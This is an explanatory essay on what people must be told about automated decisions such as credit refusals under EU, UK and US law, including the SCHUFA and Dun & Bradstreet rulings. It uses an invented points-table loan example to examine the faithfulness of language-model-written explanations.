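# Non-authoritative AI explanations of automated decisions: what people must be told, and the limits

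## How a score becomes a refusal, and where its explanation comes from

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes entirely or almost entirely, such as whether they get a loan, a job interview, an insurance policy or a welfare payment. When the answer is no, the law often requires the organisation to tell the person something about why. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easy to add a second text alongside the required one. This might be a few friendly paragraphs on what went wrong and what could help next time, labelled as for information only and not the legal basis of the decision.

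This kind of added text is a *non-authoritative explanation*. The *affected person* is the applicant or customer the decision is about. The *decision-maker* is the organisation that makes the decision and owes the legal duties, even if it bought the score from another firm. The *official notice* is the document it uses to meet those duties. Most of what follows concerns consumer credit, where the rules and evidence are most developed.

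### From data to notice

Take one refused loan. The example is an invented one, and it serves throughout. The lender awards points for four things:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Card use (how much of the card limit the applicant has drawn) | 40 | 90 |
| Length of credit history | 55 | not needed here |
| Payment record | 70 | 110 |
| Income relative to the loan | 80 | 100 |
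| **Total** | **245** | **295 or more passes** |

The applicant is 50 points short and gets no loan.

This fits the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) definition of a credit scoring system, which evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, uses a real points table for its new score, which adds up points from twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999.

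Other systems have no table to read. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built one from 32,581 public loan records. Four tree-based models and a neural network each estimate the chance that the applicant will default, and a second, small network combines the five estimates into one probability. The system classes the applicant as a likely defaulter if that probability is 0.362 or higher. Pratama and Tseng chose this cutoff with a standard formula that they call economically arbitrary, and they argue that the choice of cutoff affects a lender's costs more than the choice of model does.

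A refusal depends on both the score and the cutoff. With a cutoff of 240, the example applicant would have received the loan on the same data. An explanation that covers only the applicant's cards and payments leaves out the cutoff.

A person may also review an application after it is scored and before a decision is made. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the credit-notice rule, covers lenders whose staff review applications in a "gray band" near the cutoff. If staff refuse such an application, the stated reasons must come from both the scoring and the review. If an application is refused on its score alone, the reasons must relate only to factors in the score. Whoever writes the notice therefore has to know at which stage the application failed.

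The lender then gives the official notice, which in the United States must state the *principal reasons*, the main factors that actually led to the refusal. It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary accepts "length of residence", for example, without requiring "too short a period of residence". The example applicant's notice might say only "card use; payment record", so a lender might understandably want to add something.

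Someone has to decide what information the language model receives to write the added explanation. The prompt template in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes the three features that most influenced the prediction and whether each raised or lowered it, the person's data beside typical values for accepted people, the predicted probability, and the decision threshold. It also includes the person's protected attributes (characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin that discrimination law covers), with a note that the scoring model did not use them. In that design, the writing model receives more information about the person than the scoring model did, but only a summary of how the scoring model behaved.

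### When another firm supplies the score

A lender that builds its own system controls every one of these steps, but many lenders do not build their own. According to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer and bank supervisor, either a scoring company or a bank's own staff may develop the model. The bank still chooses where in its process to use the score, how much weight to give it, and where to set the cutoff based on how much risk it is willing to take.

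SCHUFA describes the same division from the supplier's side. Each provider sets its own conditions and adds data that SCHUFA does not hold, such as income and occupation, so SCHUFA cannot tell a consumer which score will lead to a contract. In the example, a supplier like SCHUFA could know about the cards, the history and the payments, but only the lender would know the income and the figure of 295.

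This arrangement can leave the affected person with nobody who can or will explain the refusal. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it withheld the individual elements and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not have supplied the missing details because, as the court observed, a lender in that position generally does not have them.

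SCHUFA was right that the lender issues the refusal. But the German court that referred the case also found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A lender can formally set the cutoff and still follow the supplier's score nearly every time. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

US rules address the split by requiring the notice to identify both firms. When a credit report contributed to a refusal, the lender must disclose the score it used, the range of possible scores, who supplied the score, and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of credit enquiries is among them). Under the Federal Reserve's *Adverse Action Disclosures*, the notice must also state that the credit reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. Under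 the CFPB commentary, the key factors do not replace the lender's own principal reasons, so an applicant may get one list about the score and another about the refusal. An outside firm may send the notice, and the lender is not liable for that firm's mistakes if the lender passed on accurate information in time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent them.

A language model at the lender has the same limits. In the example, the supplier gives a total of 165 points for card use, credit history and payment record, and the lender adds 80 points for income. If the supplier sends only "165" and "card use", no prompt can get the model to recover how the 165 points divide among the three factors.

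### The possible sources of an explanation

The most direct explanation is the rule itself. The example applicant could read the table, add up the points and see the shortfall. SCHUFA offers something close to this for its new score, with a tool that it says lets people calculate the score from their own data without any statistical expertise. SCHUFA reports that only about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores now use the new one, and expects about 50 percent of customers to do so by the end of 2026. Even a consumer who can calculate the score exactly does not know the lender's cutoff.

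When the rule is too complicated to read, lenders use a *feature attribution*, which divides a score among its inputs to show how much each one raised or lowered it. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives a made-up refusal in which a credit score of 580 contributes −0.35, an income of $28,000 contributes −0.25, a debt of $10,000 −0.15, and length of employment +0.10. The usual method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory and compares the applicant with a *baseline*, which is a person or group. Against a baseline of full marks, the example applicant loses 50 points on card use, 40 on payment record and 20 on income, but another baseline could change the order.

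A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. With 90 points for card use instead of 40, the total would be exactly 295 and the applicant would pass. A perfect payment record alone would bring the total only to 285, but perfect marks for both payment record and income would bring it to 305. *Recourse* is a change the person can make that would turn the refusal into an acceptance. A counterfactual may or may not offer recourse, depending on whether the applicant can make the change it describes.

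A language model can reword any of these. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* recommends this role for drafting refusal letters: another method first produces ranked reasons, and the language model turns them into readable prose as "a rendering engine, not a decision engine". (There the model drafts the official notice itself. The same technique can produce a separate added text.)

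A language model given the applicant's data and the outcome, but no access to the scoring system, will still produce reasons, but these are guesses based on what people generally write about credit. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this role, which it calls "autonomous explainer", and that of "translator" on a public set of loans. The translator only had to return a supplied ranking of factors as a list, and did so almost without error. The autonomous explainer, without worked examples, matched on average fewer than one of the four most important factors. Because the translator returned only a list of names, its result doesn't show whether a model writing in prose would correctly state what caused the score or whether a factor raised or lowered it.

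The remaining case has no separate scoring system. An employer might give a language model a pile of CVs and ask which applicants to reject, then ask the same model why. The employer has no points table to check the answer against, and the model's explanation is another output, not a record of the computation that led to the rejection.

An affected person cannot tell where an explanation came from by reading it. "Your card balances were high compared with your limits" could be a line from the rule, a reworded attribution, or a guess that happened to be right.

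### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the decision. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Here is a sentence about the example applicant that is plausible and false:

> "Your application would have been approved if your income had been higher relative to the loan."

The applicant already has 80 of the 100 points available for income, and the missing 20 would bring the total to only 265, which still fails. Most people would believe the explanation anyway, because lenders do refuse people who ask to borrow too much for their income. An applicant who trusted it might come back with a better-paid job, or ask for a smaller loan, and be refused again.

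Language models are good at writing sentences of this kind. But in the one case that Pratama and Tseng audited in detail, the model wrote that the applicant's income raised the risk, even though the attributions in its prompt scored income as lowering it.

Checking faithfulness is harder than the definition suggests, because the check depends on what the explanation claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that when an explanation picks out a factor, a reader can take it to mean that the outcome depended on that factor, or that the factor was enough to produce the outcome. "You were refused because of your card use" is true in the first sense, since full marks for card use would have reversed the refusal. It is false in the second, because the same applicant, still with 40 points for card use,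 would pass at 305 with full marks for payment record and income. The applicant can't tell from the wording which sense the lender meant. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the choice between them must depend on the explanation's purpose and setting. That seems right, and it means that a lender cannot certify an added text as faithful without first deciding what the text asserts.

### Cause, justification and stated reasons

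People use the words "the explanation" for at least three things, and much of the confusion about added texts comes from sliding between them.

The *cause* of the score is the data and the rule that together produced 245. An attribution is evidence about this cause, but it can be incomplete. In Pratama and Tseng's system, a previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs, so it seemed almost irrelevant. But the loan's internal grade, which ranked second, already reflected the borrower's credit history. An explanation based on the attributions would omit the earlier default, even though it had affected the outcome through the grade.

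Another is the *justification* for using the score, or for counting a given factor at all. Suppose the lender shows that people who draw most of their card limit default more often. That is a reason to include card use in the table, but it doesn't explain why this applicant got 40. The German provision that the CJEU quoted in 2023 concerned justification. It allowed scoring only with data demonstrably relevant to the predicted behaviour, under a scientifically recognised statistical method. People can dispute the justification even when the cause is fully public. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reported that, after SCHUFA published its new scoring rule, a consumer whose rating had dropped to "good" complained that the drop was neither transparent nor justified. The consumer could identify no change for the worse in their finances.

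The third is the set of *stated reasons*, which the decision-maker gives in the official notice to meet its legal duty. These need to match the cause of the refusal, but US law does not require them to justify it. Under the CFPB commentary, for example, if the age of the applicant's car was an actual reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

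A lender that sends the example applicant two paragraphs about card balances probably means to describe the cause of the refusal, perhaps with a little justification mixed in. But the applicant now has two documents from the same lender and may well read both as the lender's reasons, and a court might too. Can a decision-maker share the added text without making it legally part of its stated reasons?

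## The European and British rights to an explanation

Whether an added text can stay outside the official reasons depends partly on what the law already requires the decision-maker to explain. Some laws require only a general notice that an organisation uses software for certain kinds of decision. Others require an individual explanation of how the software reached one person's result.

Australia will introduce a duty of general notice on 10 December 2026. Organisations under its Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decision their computer programs make about people, and which kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty also covers decisions that staff finalise after a program has done a substantial part of the work. If the lender in the loan example were Australian, its policy might say that a program assesses loan applications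 using credit history, payment record and income. Every applicant would read the same statement, so someone who failed with 245 points could not learn the reason from it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains both duties. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give people general information about automated decisions. Article 15 lets a person ask about their own case after a refusal, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. A US lender, by contrast, has to send its reasons whenever it refuses credit, even if the applicant doesn't ask.

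### Articles 12, 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The *recitals*, non-binding introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

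Article 15(1)(h) gives a person subject to such a decision the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and envisaged consequences. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

These rights all depend on what counts as the "decision". The court counted SCHUFA's score as one largely to avoid a gap in protection, since otherwise the applicant could not have obtained the logic from either firm. A supplier whose score counts as a decision must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions itself and answer requests under Article 15. The court left the German judges to determine whether German law gave SCHUFA such an exception.

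The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023). A supplier whose customers treat the score as one factor among many could still argue that it makes no decision.

Breaking the prohibition can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which cooperated on the case. Uber had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the Dutch authority found no human intervention. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports a separate finding that Uber did not inform drivers adequately. Sterling,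 in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews. Because the authority found no human involvement, the case gives little guidance on how much would have been enough.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The doubts arose because Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but the binding list in Article 22(3) omits it. Article 22(3) does repeat the other safeguards, which are the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

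Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made the best-known case against the right in 2017. They argued that the omission was deliberate, and that "logic involved" and "envisaged consequences" describe how a system works in general, which an organisation can explain before it makes any decision. On this reading, Article 15 would give the loan applicant little more than the Australian privacy policy does. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision.

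The CJEU settled the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, largely on the second line of reasoning. According to the court, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), which they cannot do fully unless they understand the reasons for a decision. The court therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced for that person. The sceptics were right that Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation, but the court found the right in Article 15 and used the recital to interpret it.

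### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The company later gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly explain the refusal. The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts.

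The Austrian data protection authority had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed, claiming a trade secret, but in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h). That ruling became final. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing further. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what the company had to tell CK.

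The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose four things:

- CK's personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and six months after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. Under the expert's approach, the loan applicant would receive the whole points table, their own row of points, the range of card use that earns 40 points, and a year of other people's results.

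#### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU started with the wording of Article 15(1)(h) instead of adopting the expert's list. That wording differs between the EU's official languages. The word for "meaningful" stresses usefulness, relevance or importance, depending on the language, and the court treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the court built its test from those two words. A person can require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

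The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. An account of how credit scoring usually works would fail this test, even if sensible and well written, and so would a language model's guess from the applicant's data. The person must also be able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used. In the loan example, an answer that mentioned card use but left out income would fail this second requirement, even though card use lowered the applicant's score the most.

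A decision-maker cannot meet the duty by explaining a calculation other than the one behind the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, had given a contradictory answer. If the profile given to the phone operator differed from the one given to CK, CK was entitled to see the one the operator had used. The company also had to explain how it had reached that result, and why it differed from the "equal weighting" result it had described.

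#### Why a formula or a full list of steps fails

The court held that an organisation cannot answer by simply handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that the organisation must still give an explanation when the system is complicated.

How this applies depends on the system. In the loan example, the points table with the applicant's own points filled in would fit on half a page, and most people could follow it. The table is a rule, but hardly a complex formula. A printout of the parameters in Pratama and Tseng's system of combined models would be complete and accurate, but no applicant could learn anything from it.

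So the law requires the readable version. Suppose a lender answered an access request with pages of technical output and added a clear summary from a language model, labelled "for information only". An ordinary applicant could understand only the summary. If the summary was accurate, the lender would have put its disclaimer on the text that Article 15 requires.

#### Changing the data

The court's one suggestion about content was that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as saying that the loan applicant would have passed with full marks for card use.

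The judgment says only that a national court "could" accept this kind of explanation, so it isn't a safe template for lenders. The person must still be able to understand which data the organisation used, and a single counterfactual rarely reveals that. For example, the statement about card use doesn't tell the applicant that income counted. Several counterfactuals, or one with a short list of the factors, would come closer to meeting the test.

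A credit agency that does not know the lender's cutoff can apply the court's suggestion only to its own score, because it cannot tell whether the lender's decision would have been different.

#### Checking the answer, and trade secrets

The Vienna court had worried that an organisation could give a false explanation without anyone noticing, so it asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to verify the explanation. The CJEU answered more narrowly that people can check whether their personal data are correct, a right that comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the duty to explain the logic. It did not require organisations to supply what a person would need to test the explanation itself, such as the expert's list of other people's scores. The explanation has to be true, but the affected person usually has to trust it or persuade a regulator or court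 to check it.

Data protection authorities and courts also decide how much a person may see when an organisation pleads a trade secret, after weighing the interests on both sides. The organisation must give them the allegedly protected information and cannot just refuse, as SCHUFA did with OQ. The same procedure applies if the explanation would expose other people's personal data. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

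This does limit secrecy, but the process is slow for the applicant. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, and the CJEU then sent the case back to the court in Vienna.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws give people rights even when the decision is not solely automated. The first is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. Member states had to write it into national law and apply it from 20 November 2026, so lenders have been subject to it for about two weeks.

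Article 18(8) of the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender has all of these duties even when someone else produced the score. CK could not have used this right, because an ordinary monthly phone contract is not a credit agreement under the directive.

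Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, for recruitment, for public benefits, and for pricing life and health insurance. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations.

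Article 86 is limited in two ways. It applies only so far as EU law does not already provide the same right, so a loan applicant who gets a full answer under the GDPR or the directive may gain nothing more from it. It also applies only to decisions that involve an AI system. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so Pratama and Tseng's trained models would count as AI systems, but a points table that the lender's staff drew up by hand probably would not.

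### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of amendments, both called the "Digital Omnibus". The package amending the AI Act is now law, but the one that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 27 July as the date it entered into force. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, it postpones the obligations in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act. For the systems listed in Annex III, these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

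Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, gave the same date before the amendments.

The right may be hard to use in practice before December 2027. The package postponed section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but did not. The applicant's reading seems more natural. Under that reading, a lender may already owe an explanation but lack the documents to write it, because suppliers do not yet have to give deployers the technical information that the Act will require. Applicants may also not know to ask for an explanation,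 because deployers do not yet have to tell them that a high-risk system was used in the decision.

The GDPR package has not changed Article 22. Under the Commission's proposal, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the changes to the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have had doubts too, since its first compromise text appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

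The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks between the institutions can begin once Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it stand. The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would mainly affect when a lender may automate a decision, with less effect on what the lender must explain afterwards.

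### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data and no longer need to meet one of the three EU exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

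In place of the general prohibition, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that an organisation takes solely by automated means. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22A defines "solely automated" as having no meaningful human involvement. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling.

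Article 22C uses the word "information" rather than "explanation", so a lender might claim to comply by telling the applicant that a program refused the loan on the basis of a credit score. An applicant who wanted more could use the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, which UK law has kept in Article 15(1)(h). But the CJEU's judgments on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider them but do not have to follow them. The old dispute about what "meaningful information" includes is therefore technically still open in Britain.

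Guidance from the UK data protection regulator tends to support the fuller reading. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which the regulator published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, separates explanations of how an organisation designs and governs a system from explanations of what happened in one person's case. It also describes six types of explanation, including the rationale for the decision, the data used and who is responsible. The guidance predates the 2025 Act and describes good practice, so a lender does not break the law merely by departing from it.

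The four rights compare as follows:

| Right | When it applies | What the person can get | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Whoever makes the automated decision, which may be the score's supplier |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing plays any part in a credit assessment | An explanation of the assessment, and a review | The lender |
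| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with significant effects that relies on a listed high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation using the system |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a way to contest it | The organisation that takes the decision |

### A lender that follows a bought score

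In the loan example, the supplier provides 165 of the applicant's 245 points, and the lender adds the rest for income. Even full marks for income would not have brought this applicant up to the cutoff. The supplier's score had therefore already ruled out the loan, although the supplier might say that the lender's income check and cutoff decide the outcome.

If that happens to most people with low scores, the supplier's score is itself a decision under the GDPR, and the applicant can ask both companies for an explanation. The supplier must explain how it arrived at 165. The lender, whose refusal is also automated, must explain the income points and the cutoff. Both answers can be correct and still leave the applicant unsure what to change, because the supplier knows that the applicant lost 50 points on card use, but only the lender knows that 50 more points would have been enough.

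Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the applicant can ask the lender to explain the whole assessment. The lender cannot do this properly if it has only a score of "165", so it will need a contract that obliges the supplier to provide the breakdown. Of the four rights, this one is the most useful to someone refused credit on a bought score, because one organisation has to give the full explanation.

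The AI Act is less clear here. Article 86 is written for cases where the organisation taking the decision also uses the AI system. A lender that receives a number from a credit agency may say that the agency uses the system and the lender only reads the result. The agency may say that it has not refused anyone a loan. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case. A court could close this one in the same way, by treating a lender that relies on the output as a user of the system, but the Act's wording does not require this.

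In the UK, the lender must provide the Article 22C safeguards because no person is involved in its refusal. A British court could adopt the SCHUFA reasoning and require the supplier to provide them too, or it could decide that only the lender took a decision.

### A person who signs off on the score

Suppose a loan officer opens the applicant's file, sees 245 points and clicks "refuse". The officer's click alone does not take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, which the CJEU drew on in the Dun & Bradstreet case, require human oversight to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender will struggle to show that its oversight meets this standard if its officers follow the score in every case.

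Suppose instead that the officer reads the file, asks about the card balances, considers approving the loan and then refuses it. The lender's decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses the firm claim to an explanation from the lender under Article 15(1)(h). The supplier may still have to explain its score, because an officer can consider each file carefully and still draw strongly on the score. The CJEU extended the word "decision" because three parties were involved and the applicant could otherwise get an explanation from nobody. That argument is weaker when the lender calculates the score itself and only two parties are involved, so it is harder to say what the applicant is owed in that case.

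The UK test gives similar results for the lender. If the officer clicks without thought, their involvement is not meaningful, so Article 22C applies. Its safeguards don't apply at all if the officer really reviews the decision, even if the score heavily influenced them. An organisation with careful reviewers may therefore owe people less explanation than one with no reviewers.

The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this result because it applies when automated processing plays any part in the assessment, whether or not an officer is involved. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that involve a human, if they are based on the system's output. It requires the lender to explain the main elements of the decision as well as the system's role in it. If the officer refused the loan partly because of an unconvincing answer about the card balances, that reason is one of the main elements.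 A language model given only the score and its feature attributions cannot report that reason, so the officer has to write it down.

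## The duty to state reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives US credit applicants a right to the reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. Most of the Act is about discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, partly because discrimination is harder to hide when lenders have to explain their decisions. A Senate committee also expected the reasons to educate applicants, who might learn that the problem was a recent change of job, or notice that the lender had acted on wrong information.

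The detailed rules are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the CFPB issues under the Act, and in the Bureau's official commentary on that section.

### What the notice must contain

Lenders call the official notice of a refusal an adverse action notice, because "adverse action" is Regulation B's term for a refusal. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must send it within 30 days of getting all the information it normally considers. The lender can either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant about the right to request them.

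The reasons must be specific. Regulation B expressly rules out saying only that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. Telling the example applicant "You scored 245 and needed 295" would be true and quite useful, but giving only that reason would break the rule, because the applicant could not tell which factors had lowered the score.

The lender must give every principal reason. The commentary sets no number, but it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It does not define how much a factor must matter to be "principal". In the loan example, card use and payment record clearly belong in the notice. Careful lenders might reasonably disagree about whether to include income, for which the applicant lost fewer points.

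The reasons a lender states must be the ones that led to the decision. A lender whose software rejects everyone with a past bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy. A lender that had enough data to make a decision cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason, even if some answers were missing. If a person judged the application without a score, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.

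A lender that uses a points table can find its reasons by subtraction, once it has chosen what to compare the applicant with. The commentary describes two comparisons and accepts other methods that give similar results. A lender that uses a complex model needs separate software to pick out the reasons, and that software can pick the wrong ones. CFPB examiners found that some auto lenders had not validated how they selected the reasons on their notices. Those reasons may have been correct, but the lenders had no good evidence that they were. A language model that rewrote the reasons in friendlier prose would have repeated any mistakes.

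### The gap an added explanation could fill

A lender can meet all these requirements without describing how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

This permission is narrower than it looks. The lender may leave out a factor's effect, but it must still identify the factor precisely. "Card use" is a doubtful reason for the example applicant, since it could refer to the number of cards, the kind of purchases or the size of the balances. The lender actually scores how much of the card limit the applicant has drawn, so "proportion of card limits in use" would be safer. The finished notice might contain only this:

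> Principal reasons: proportion of card limits in use; payment record.

Most people would guess correctly that the proportion was too high, but other factors are harder to guess. Someone refused because of "number of credit accounts" may have had too many or too few, depending on the lender, and the lender does not have to disclose which. The notice also does not have to include the points, the cutoff or any advice about what to do.

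The lender has most of this information already, and a language model could turn it into two helpful paragraphs in seconds:

> You were using most of the credit available on your cards, which lowered your score more than anything else. Paying down those balances could make a future application more likely to succeed.

The first of those sentences adds a direction and a ranking, and the second adds advice. These are the boldest claims in the added text, but Regulation B requires none of them, so the checks a lender runs to comply with it do not cover them. A lender might have thoroughly tested whether its software selects the right factors, but never tested whether it ranks them correctly or whether a lower balance would raise the score by enough.

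The short notice is often legally safer for a lender, but it provides little of the education the Senate committee intended, which is a fair reason to want something better.

### Credit reports and key factors

When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires the lender to also disclose the credit score and its *key factors*. The lender must include the date the score was created and notice of the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute mistakes in it (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

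The Act defines key factors as the elements that lowered a person's score, listed in order of how much each lowered it. The key factors for a score must therefore be ranked, although Regulation B does not require a ranking of the reasons for a refusal.

The key factors and the principal reasons can differ. Suppose a second applicant goes to the same lender and gets full marks for card use (90) and payment record (110), 55 points for length of credit history, and only 20 for income. The supplier's part of the score is 255 and the total is 275, so the lender refuses the loan. Only the length of the credit history could have lowered the supplier's score, so that is the key factor. But the applicant lost 80 points on income, which the supplier never saw. A language model given only the supplier's key factors might advise the applicant to wait a few years for a longer credit history, without mentioning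 the option of borrowing less.

Under the FCRA, employers, landlords and insurers, like lenders, must send a notice when they turn someone down based on a consumer report, the Act's term for reports like those from credit agencies. ECOA covers only lenders, so neither Act requires an employer to give rejected candidates a statement of reasons if it scores CVs with its own software and uses no outside report.

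A lender's duties depend on where its data came from. If it gets an applicant's rental history from a reporting company, the FCRA requires it to identify that company and tell the applicant about the right to dispute the record. Those duties do not arise if the applicant uploads the same history, but the lender must still list rental history among its reasons if it was a principal one.

### The withdrawn circulars

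The CFPB published two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it stated that lenders must give reasons even if they use a complicated algorithm or do not understand their own technology well enough to comply.

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may use the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms only if those reasons are specific and accurate. Otherwise, instead of ticking the closest reason, the lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

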